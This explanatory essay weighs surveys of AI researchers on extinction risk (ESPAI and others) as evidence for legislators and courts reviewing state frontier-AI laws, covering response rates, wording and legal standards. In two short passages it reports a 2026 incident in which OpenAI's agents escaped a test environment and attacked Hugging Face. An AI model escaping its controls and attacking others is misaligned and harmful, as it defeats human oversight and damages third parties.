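# Surveys of AI Researchers on Extinction Risk as Evidence for Lawmakers and Courts

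## Why a survey of researchers matters to a judge or a legislator

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has polled people who publish at the leading AI conferences about the future of their field. One question in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The most commonly reported median answer is 5 percent, and the wave published in September 2026 gave 10 percent on its general question. A legislator who wants to regulate AI could cite these numbers as support.

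A court might have to weigh these surveys if a developer challenged a state AI safety law. A state might require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans, or forbid them to train a model until they have run certain tests, to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. A developer might then sue in federal court under the First Amendment, which protects speech, arguing that the state is burdening a real industry to prevent an imaginary harm. With no accident statistics, the state's lawyers would have to rely on laboratory tests, the warnings of individual scientists, and the surveys, and the judge would have to decide what the surveys prove.

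No American court appears to have decided that case yet, though most of its parts now exist. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with laws on the most advanced AI models. The law firm Akerman describes the Illinois act, SB 315, as requiring developers to publish how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, much as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already do.

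No developer seems to have sued over any of those three acts. The suits so far concern related statutes, and Elon Musk's company xAI has brought several of them. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on software that produces fake nude images of people. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban on September 4, 2026, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. In Colorado, xAI challenged SB 24-205, an act against discrimination by automated systems, but the legislature rewrote it before any court ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Only the California suit, over AB 2013, which makes developers summarise their training data, has so far produced a ruling that deals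 with speech at any length.

The Colorado complaint still shows why a legislature wants to record its evidence before anyone sues. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) quotes xAI's objection that the act "lacks any statement of purpose or legislative findings" to show that the discrimination it prohibits exists. Legislative findings are statements of fact that lawmakers write into a statute to explain why they passed it. The law firm Baker Botts, in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), lists the same gap among the grounds for xAI's separate equal-protection claim.

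Where the evidence appears in the legislative record probably matters too. In the California case, xAI argued that AB 2013 was really about rooting out bias, citing remarks in a state Senate analysis of the bill. The judge gave the remarks little weight because they came from a supporter's testimony rather than from a legislator. He was deciding what the act was for rather than whether a danger exists, but a survey that a campaigner mentioned once at a hearing will probably still help a state less than one that the legislature cites in its findings.

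### How an AI law becomes a speech case

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that a government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. All three frontier acts compel such publication. The seriousness of the First Amendment problem depends on what the company has to write. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, because the reports required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid demanding judgments. A published framework on catastrophic risk falls between the two, because a developer can describe its testing procedures as fact but may have to give an opinion on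 how grave a risk is.

A developer can also argue that building the model is itself expression. xAI said in its Colorado suit that the act forced developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). According to Baker Botts, the company claimed protection for the training, fine-tuning, instructions and outputs of its chatbot Grok, and relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about how social media platforms select what their users see. Colorado replaced the act before any court tested the argument. The argument would be weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, since such a limit applies regardless of what the model outputs. But if a court accepted it there, even a law that requires no disclosure could become a free-speech case.

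### Three levels of review

Courts review some laws much more strictly than others. Most economic regulation faces rational-basis review, which requires only a rational link between the law and a legitimate aim. Laws that burden speech can face intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts use a version from the *Central Hudson* case, which asks whether the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than it must. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test and the usual one for laws that dictate what a speaker says, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law, and few laws survive it. The rule from the *Zauderer* case is near the lenient end and gives states extra room to require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual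 and uncontroversial".

How much the survey helps the state defend a law depends on the standard of review. Under rational-basis review, a legislature needs almost no evidence on the record, so the survey is helpful but not necessary. Under strict scrutiny, a summary of researchers' estimates would probably not be enough to uphold a law by itself. The survey matters most under intermediate scrutiny, where courts following the Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting* decisions ask whether the legislature had substantial evidence for its prediction.

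The middle is also where the California case has landed for now. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help the public compare AI models on the market, and he applied *Central Hudson* in preference to the gentler *Zauderer* rule. He thought it too early to say whether the act demanded more than necessary, and he warned that xAI might yet have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed. At the hearing on November 18 the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of the company's case, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Ten days later the court had still published no decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

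A survey of researchers could hurt a state's case if the state cited it to defend a law requiring developers to warn customers about extinction risk. Courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and about the weedkiller glyphosate. They reasoned that scientists disagreed about the risk, so the warnings were controversial and failed the *Zauderer* test. A developer could cite the same survey to show that researchers disagree about extinction.

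### Legislative and adjudicative facts

Courts treat claims about the world in general differently from claims about the parties in a case. The administrative-law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis named the two kinds of fact in 1942. Adjudicative facts concern the particular parties and events in a case, and normally go to a jury. The evidence treatise containing *§ 44.02 Adjudicative and Legislative Facts* gives the example of the value of stolen property, which the prosecution must prove in a theft trial. Legislative facts are general facts about the world that bear on what the law should be or whether it is valid. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc*, a federal court quoted the standard definition, which describes them as relevant to "legal reasoning and the lawmaking process". Judges rely on legislative facts more often than the name suggests. A comment on Minnesota's evidence rules, published by the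 state legislature, gives the example of *Beaudette v. Frana* (1969), in which the state's highest court considered how various kinds of conduct might affect the integrity of marriages in general.

The distinction matters in practice because Federal Rule of Evidence 201, which governs judicial notice, covers only adjudicative facts. Judicial notice is a judge's acceptance of a fact without formal proof. The rule allows it only when a fact is beyond reasonable dispute, either because people in the area generally know it or because a source of unquestionable accuracy settles it. A typical example is whether a certain bank had federal deposit insurance. The advisory committee that drafted the rule wrote in its notes that no rule deals with judicial notice of legislative facts, and the comment on *Judicial Notice* in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions repeats the point for trial judges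 in the western states.

The chance that AI will cause human extinction is a legislative fact when a state offers it in defence of a statute. It doesn't depend on which developer sued or which state the suit came from, and the court needs it to decide whether the law is valid, not what the developer did. The judge may therefore read ESPAI in the state's brief, or find it independently, without applying the conditions of Rule 201, which no estimate of extinction risk could meet.

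The freedom to cite studies in a brief helps the developer as much as the state, since the developer can cite its own studies just as easily. It also removes a safeguard, because a survey cited in a brief comes without a witness, and there may be no chance to cross-examine the people who wrote the questions. A judge who is uneasy about this can hold a hearing with experts on both sides, as judges in constitutional cases often do.

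Whether a claim about AI danger is a legislative or an adjudicative fact depends on how a party uses it. Four nonprofit groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a California state court to freeze the development of more advanced models. Their press release, published by the Orlando Advocate as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, cites expert warnings that uncontrollable AI could end in human extinction. The plaintiffs are suing under a general law against unfair business practices, not defending a statute about catastrophic AI risk, and they will have to show that these five companies' conduct threatens the public. That is much closer to an adjudicative fact, and a survey about AI in general would address only part of it.

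### Response rate, median and mean

Suppose a pollster asks 25 researchers for the probability, in percent, that AI will cause human extinction, and five reply. The response rate is the share of people invited who answered, here 5 out of 25, or 20 percent. In order, the replies are 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65. The median is the middle reply, 5. The mean is the sum of the replies divided by the number of replies, here 81 divided by 5, or 16.2.

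If the researcher who answered 65 percent had answered 95 instead, the mean would rise by six points to 22.2 percent, but the median would stay at 5 percent. Because one extreme answer can move the mean this much, people who summarise lopsided answers usually prefer the median. But a median of 5 percent does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect extinction, or that researchers agree on 5 percent. Only one of the five researchers in the example gave that answer. Neither the mean nor the median tells us anything about the views of the 20 people who did not respond.

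The invented replies reproduce the median and mean from a real survey. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, 1,321 researchers answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with its own results from an audience at Harvard. A lawyer for the state could accurately quote either number, though the mean is more than three times the median.

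### What researchers believe and how large the risk is

A state can offer a survey like this to prove that AI researchers, or a good share of them, believe their field carries a real chance of catastrophe. It can also offer the survey to prove that the chance is about 5 or 10 percent. It is easy to slip from the first claim to the second, but the survey is much better evidence for the first.

The Harvard paper reports how people at a public event on AI risk answered a version of the ESPAI question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band and their mean was 50.5 percent, compared with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the researchers. The paper attributes the difference to several likely causes, including an audience that had chosen to attend, a change in the wording, the use of bands instead of free numbers, and the more than two years between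 the surveys. Both results can be accurate records of what each group believed, but they cannot both be accurate measurements of the same risk.

Before a court treats researchers' beliefs as evidence of the risk itself, it needs some reason to think those beliefs are accurate. In some fields that reason is easy to find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reported the 2023 wave, cites a survey in which specialists forecast that wind energy costs would fall by 37 to 49 percent by 2050. Those specialists had a long record of past prices to reason from, and anyone can compare their forecast with actual prices over time. Researchers forecasting human extinction have no earlier cases to learn from, and nobody would be alive to check the forecast if it came true.

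Evidence of what people believe has legal uses even when it doesn't prove the belief true. A group of outside organisations filed a brief supporting California in the AB 2013 appeal, arguing that the state clearly has an interest because it is under pressure to regulate AI. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* treats the brief's list of almost 30 signatories as evidence of that pressure. This kind of argument requires only that many people are worried. A survey of researchers also shows that people who build and study the technology share the worry, which makes it hard for a developer to call the legislature's fear a fantasy. But a survey alone cannot show a judge that the danger is large enough to justify a particular burden, and the developer will press that point under intermediate or strict scrutiny.

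Some objections to ESPAI concern what researchers believe, and others concern whether their beliefs are good evidence of the risk. A low response rate weakens the claim about belief, since the researchers who did not respond may think differently from those who did. Doubts about whether AI researchers know anything special about extinction affect only the inference from belief to risk. Question wording can undermine both. If a small change in the question changes the answer a lot, it is unclear what the respondents believed, and a court has less reason to trust the number as an estimate of the risk.

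## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 to 2024

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. The questions have changed little. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes that wave as a rerun of the first with almost identical questions, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the next wave the same way. The mailing list changed much more, growing from two conferences to six venues, and in 2024 it included many people who should not have been on it.

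### Who received an invitation

In each wave, Grace's team emailed people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. Most of these venues are conferences, because AI researchers tend to publish their main results as peer-reviewed conference papers. One paper was enough to qualify, so the people contacted included both well-known professors and researchers who had just published their first paper.

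For the 2016 wave, the team wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the most prestigious machine-learning conferences. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 of the 1,634 authors replied, or 21 percent. In 2022 the team invited a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because it was sharing its address list with another survey. It received 738 replies between June 12 and August 3, a 17 percent response rate, though 202 of those respondents did not finish the survey.

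The 2023 wave was much bigger. The team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), gathered about 21,800 names, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published after peer review in October 2025, reports 2,778 replies and a response rate of 15 percent. That rate excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed, and including them would lower it to just under 14 percent. Of those who responded, 95 percent finished the survey.

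The team checked whether respondents from the new venues held different opinions, which would skew the comparison with 2022, and the difference seems small. More than half of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions closely matched those of the full sample. Respondents from the old and new venues differed by about three months on when machines will outperform people at every task.

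AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The fullest press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and 2,052 replied, about 10 percent. It then removed people invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for the analysis. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also reports that about a tenth replied. Both accounts are second-hand, so a lawyer should check the figures against AI Impacts' own paper before putting them in a brief.

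In 2024 the team excluded 472 people, or 23 percent of those who replied. A developer's lawyer would want to know who they were and how the team identified them, but Portfolio explains neither. One possible cause is the way the team finds email addresses. In 2023 it searched publications and other sources for addresses that matched the authors' names, which can turn up a namesake. The 2023 article lists many answers that the team threw out, such as probabilities above 100 percent, but no people invited by mistake. If the 2023 list had the same fault, some of the 2,778 respondents were not the researchers the team meant to reach, and part of any change between 2023 and 2024 could come from the 2024 exclusions.

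The mistaken invitations also make the 2024 response rate uncertain. Dividing the 1,580 valid replies by all 19,874 invitations gives 8 percent, but the mistaken invitations should first be subtracted from that total, and Portfolio does not report how many there were. If people invited by mistake replied about as often as the intended recipients, the true rate is still near 10 percent.

Portfolio reports that the team thinks its 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies building the most advanced models, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The frontier acts regulate these companies. The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the July 2026 incident, described by SMARTmania, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A legislature that cites the 2024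 wave is citing researchers' views from the end of 2024, which may have changed since.

### Payment, reminders and a vague invitation

According to the journal article, the team running the 2023 survey sent an announcement, then an invitation, then at least four reminders. The main group received its invitations on October 15 and its reminders on October 17, 20, 22 and 23, and the survey closed on October 24.

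The survey typically took about 16 minutes. To test whether payment would help, the team offered about 1,000 people $50 or an equivalent charitable donation and invited about 1,000 others without a reward. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to the whole list, including those first offered nothing. Payment may also attract people who have no strong feelings about AI risk and would otherwise delete the email.

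The team also kept the invitation vague, because people already worried about human extinction might have been keener to answer a survey announced as being about it. The emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". But they also linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and named some of the researchers and their institutions, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey covered extinction. Neither a payment nor a vague email can show whether the people who didn't answer hold different views.

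Other parts of the procedure would help a state that had to defend the survey. The University of Bonn's ethics committee approved the project. The team preregistered the 2023 wave by publicly recording its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. It tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, and it published the full questionnaire and the anonymised answers. In December 2024 Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author, published a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code on the AI Impacts blog. A developer's expert can therefore rerun the analysis, even if there is no witness to cross-examine.

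Two grant-makers, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the 2022 and 2023 research, and an AI developer could cite that funding as a sign of bias.

### Four questions about catastrophe

Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey short. Four of the questions relate to catastrophe.

Nearly everyone answered the first question, which is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The best is an extremely good effect, such as people flourishing much more than before. The next three are mostly good, roughly neutral and mostly bad, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human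 extinction)".

Each respondent in 2023 also received one of three questions that ask about extinction directly. All three begin "What probability do you put on", and all three contain the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The rest of the wording differs:

- The general question joins the two phrases with "future AI advances causing".
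- The control question joins them with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing".
- The century question uses the general wording and adds "within the next 100 years" at the end.

About half of the 2023 respondents were randomly assigned the general question, and about a quarter were assigned each of the others. In 2022 the team used only the general and control questions. The article's 2016 figure comes from the HLMI question.

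None of the four questions is about extinction alone. The HLMI question mentions extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the other three add permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. A legislative finding that "researchers see a 5 percent chance of human extinction" would therefore misstate the results of every wave. The HLMI question also covers only how bad respondents expect HLMI to be if it arrives, not how likely they think it is to arrive. Only the century question has a deadline, so a respondent who answers 10 percent to the general question might be thinking of the next twenty years or the next thousand.

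### What researchers answered

The table gives the main results. In each wave the response rate covers the whole survey, while the number answering covers the one question.

| Wave | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Question | Number answering | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | HLMI "extremely bad" | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | HLMI "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
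| | | | | General | 149 | 5% or 10% | – | – |
| | | | | Control | 162 | 5% or 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| | | | | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| | | | | Control | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| | | | | Century | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | General | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| | | | | All three combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

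The number of invitations for 2022 is an estimate based on the 738 replies and the 17 percent response rate. The journal article shows the means for the extinction questions only in a bar chart, and the 16.2 percent for 2023 comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The article gives the 2022 medians only as 5 or 10 percent. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, except for the combined median, which comes from SMARTmania.

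Anyone who quotes the last column for 2023 has to choose between "at least 10 percent" and "more than 10 percent", because the journal article uses both. In the section on extinction, the authors write that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance". Elsewhere, including in the abstract, the summary of results and a chart in the appendix, they count people who gave 10 percent or more. The abstract of the January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also uses "at least".

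"At least 10 percent" is correct because the control question has a median of 10 percent. If 51 percent of respondents had given more than 10 percent, the median would be above 10, so the 51 percent must include people who answered exactly 10. Writing "more than" is a small error, but it would embarrass a state that copied it into a finding, because many people pick round numbers like 10.

Round numbers also explain most of the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024, when the median on the general question doubled from 5 to 10 percent. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents already gave 10 percent or more, and at least half gave 5 percent or less, so hardly anyone was in between. If another 3 or 4 percent of respondents had moved from 5 to 10, the median would have doubled. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The share giving at least 10 percent across all three questions rose only from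 about 47 to 51 percent, weighting each question's 2023 answers by its number of respondents. Saying that researchers' estimate of extinction risk has doubled would be true of the median, but a developer could fairly call it misleading.

Answers to the HLMI question moved the other way between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median stayed at 5 percent, as it had been in 2016. The survey series therefore doesn't show concern rising steadily, and a state that claimed otherwise would have to explain why it had left out the question that nearly everyone answered. The mean on the general question in 2023 was 16.2 percent, well above the HLMI question's 9 percent, which is a reason to ask how much the wording matters.

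Most respondents were not confident that HLMI would lead to either an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of those optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. Across the whole sample, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. That last figure is probably the most useful for a state that only has to show that the worry is common among researchers, since it comes from the largest group of respondents and does not depend on who is right.

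Citation counts and type of employer made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, as did 56 percent of those with at least 10,000. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among those with 20 years or more in their field. On the extinction questions, the median estimate was 5 percent in both universities and industry. It was 10 percent among people who had studied in Asia and 5 percent among those who had studied in Europe or North America.

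One figure in the article's appendix looks wrong. In one table, 71 percent of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 percent of people who had thought little about it. But the next table gives people who had thought more a median of 5 percent for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71 percent of them answered above 10. The total doesn't fit either. The two percentages would amount to about 790 and 210 people, nearly all of the roughly 1,030 in the whole sample who gave 10 percent or more, leaving almost none among the other 970 respondents. A safer figure comes from the extinction questions, where the median was 9 percent for people who had thought a lot and 5 percent for people who had thought little. The article cautions that thinking about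 the subject may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about it more.

### Other answers that either side could cite

Legislatures and developers can draw on more in these surveys than the extinction estimates. The most consistent result is support for research on AI safety. In 2016, 49 percent of respondents thought society should give it more priority. The figure was 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023, and Portfolio gives 72 percent for 2024. These results are strong evidence of agreement about research, but weaker evidence for a legal duty to test models or publish safety plans, because the surveys did not include questions about legal duties.

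The team asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and the answers were divided. In 2023, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34 percent chose slower, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent faster. Support for a "much slower" pace rose, but only from 5 to 9 percent. A state could not use these answers to defend a pause in training, and a developer challenging the pause would probably cite them against the state.

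The team also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2023, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the figures were 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43 percent for AI causing a catastrophe. These answers support a law aimed at weapons or deepfakes better than one aimed at AI that escapes human control. As the article acknowledges, the answers also don't show whether respondents were concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible if it happened.

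The result most helpful to developers comes from 2023, when the team asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Eleven percent chose "almost entirely" and 44 percent chose "to a large extent". A developer could argue that most researchers think the public's fears rest on a mistake. The state could reply that the question covers every fear people have about AI, including far-fetched ones, and that a researcher can think the public is confused and still see a 10 percent chance of extinction.

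The survey's forecasts of when HLMI will arrive matter to a legislature that wants to justify acting now. The team combined respondents' forecasts to find the year by which HLMI has a 50 percent chance of being possible. That year was 2061 in the 2016 wave and 2060 in the 2022 wave (AI Impacts first reported 2059, then revised its calculations). It dropped to 2047 in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, to 2042 in 2024. When the team asked instead when machines could do every occupation, the dates were much later, at 2138 in 2016, 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The two questions sound alike, and the team does not know why the answers differ so much. A state's lawyer could cite 2042 from the 2024 wave, and the developer's lawyer could respond with 2098 from the same respondents.

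## Other polls of researchers and forecasters

A developer who attacks ESPAI will probably bring other surveys to court. In one, the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2 percent. In another, only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The state can also cite polls, including one in which more than a third of language researchers thought an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the pollsters asked different people different questions.

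### Surveys of AI researchers

The survey most like ESPAI dates from 2019. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences that ESPAI used in 2016 and 2022, and 524 (20 percent) replied. They also recontacted the 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, and 84 replied. They asked how likely each of ESPAI's five kinds of long-run outcome would be if human-level machines arrived. The median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in the 2016 ESPAI.

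A developer could fairly quote the 2 percent, but it is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried. Their average overall outlook, on a scale where 0 means "more or less neutral" and 1 means "on balance good", was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the 2019 respondents also answered about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, which is a lower bar than ESPAI's HLMI, which has to beat human workers at all of them. The 2 percent comes from 373 answers, from roughly 12 percent of the people the team contacted.

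The state should not call this survey an independent check on ESPAI, because Zhang and a co-author, Allan Dafoe, also helped write the 2016 ESPAI paper, and Open Philanthropy helped fund both projects.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a narrower field, natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It targeted the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them, about 5 percent, took part. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, so many of the 6,323 may never have heard of it, and the 5 percent is not quite a response rate. Twitter alone brought in 37 percent of respondents. Americans made up 58 percent of the sample but only 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association.

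Respondents said whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed at least weakly. The state would want to cite this figure, but "plausibly" does not correspond to any particular probability. A researcher who puts the chance at 1 percent might agree, while another who puts it at 5 percent might disagree.

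Many respondents disliked the statement. Some said they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think the 36 percent agreement rate understates how many are seriously concerned about AI's harms. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the systems. The severe wording is an advantage for a law about catastrophes, because people worried only about lesser harms would have agreed with a milder statement.

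The largest survey, and probably the most useful to a developer, comes from University College London (UCL). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI-related papers in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from only 4.3 percent of the people they emailed. A developer who dismisses ESPAI because only 10 or 15 percent replied will have trouble relying on this survey.

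The UCL team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of them, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use, 9.9 percent for misuse and 8.8 percent for misinformation. The state could point out that 4 percent of answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control, and 1 percent concerned human disempowerment. Together the three categories cover 8.4 percent of the answers, or less if the team put some answers in more than one of them.

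*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by team member Karanam, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data, because the team asked for a single greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction might still name deepfakes, which are already doing harm. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' first concern, which would matter if a legislature claimed that it was.

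O'Donovan and colleagues also object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, that demanding probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty, and that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their own survey is less open to this last objection, since its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists grants from UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder.

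Their paper also summarises three polls that touch on regulation or the pace of AI:

- In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board. A developer could use this to argue that the danger is remote.
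- The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation, which helps the state.
- Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8 percent, and classed 41 percent of them as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits.

Low response rates are therefore normal in this field, but an opponent could quote a warning sent out with an older survey. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of Oxford polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, published in 2016. In their letter to the hundred most-cited researchers, they warned that the questionnaire would "only reflect the actual views of researchers if we get nearly everybody" to answer.

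### Forecasting panels

Some pollsters recruit people for their skill at prediction as well as their knowledge of AI. One example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with an accurate record on earlier forecasting questions. Only some of the 169 participants were AI specialists. The institute assembled the group itself, so the tournament has no response rate like ESPAI's.

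The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. These figures come from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, and a lawyer should confirm them in the institute's own report before quoting them.

The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, and the two groups debated for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views. A developer could argue that the experts had four months to convince skilled forecasters and failed, and the state could argue that the forecasters likewise failed to convince the experts. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would embarrass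 them by checking a forecast for 2100. That explanation is a reason for caution about both groups' medians, including the reassuring one. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

The institute has since checked the short-range forecasts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. The state can cite this to argue that the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk is too low. But the check cannot show that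 they underestimated extinction risk, which is a different mistake from predicting too low a score on a mathematics test.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by its end. According to Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article, the overall medians for experts were 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, while those for superforecasters were 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent. These answers are about 17 months newer than ESPAI's latest wave, but they predate the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

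The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for conditional forecasts. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow, and 10 percent if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A state that quotes the 10 percent has to include that condition. A court would also want to know the size of the panel and how many people declined to join, but the institute's post gives neither.

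### Two small polls from autumn 2026

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in autumn 2026. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, about a third chose a slower pace.
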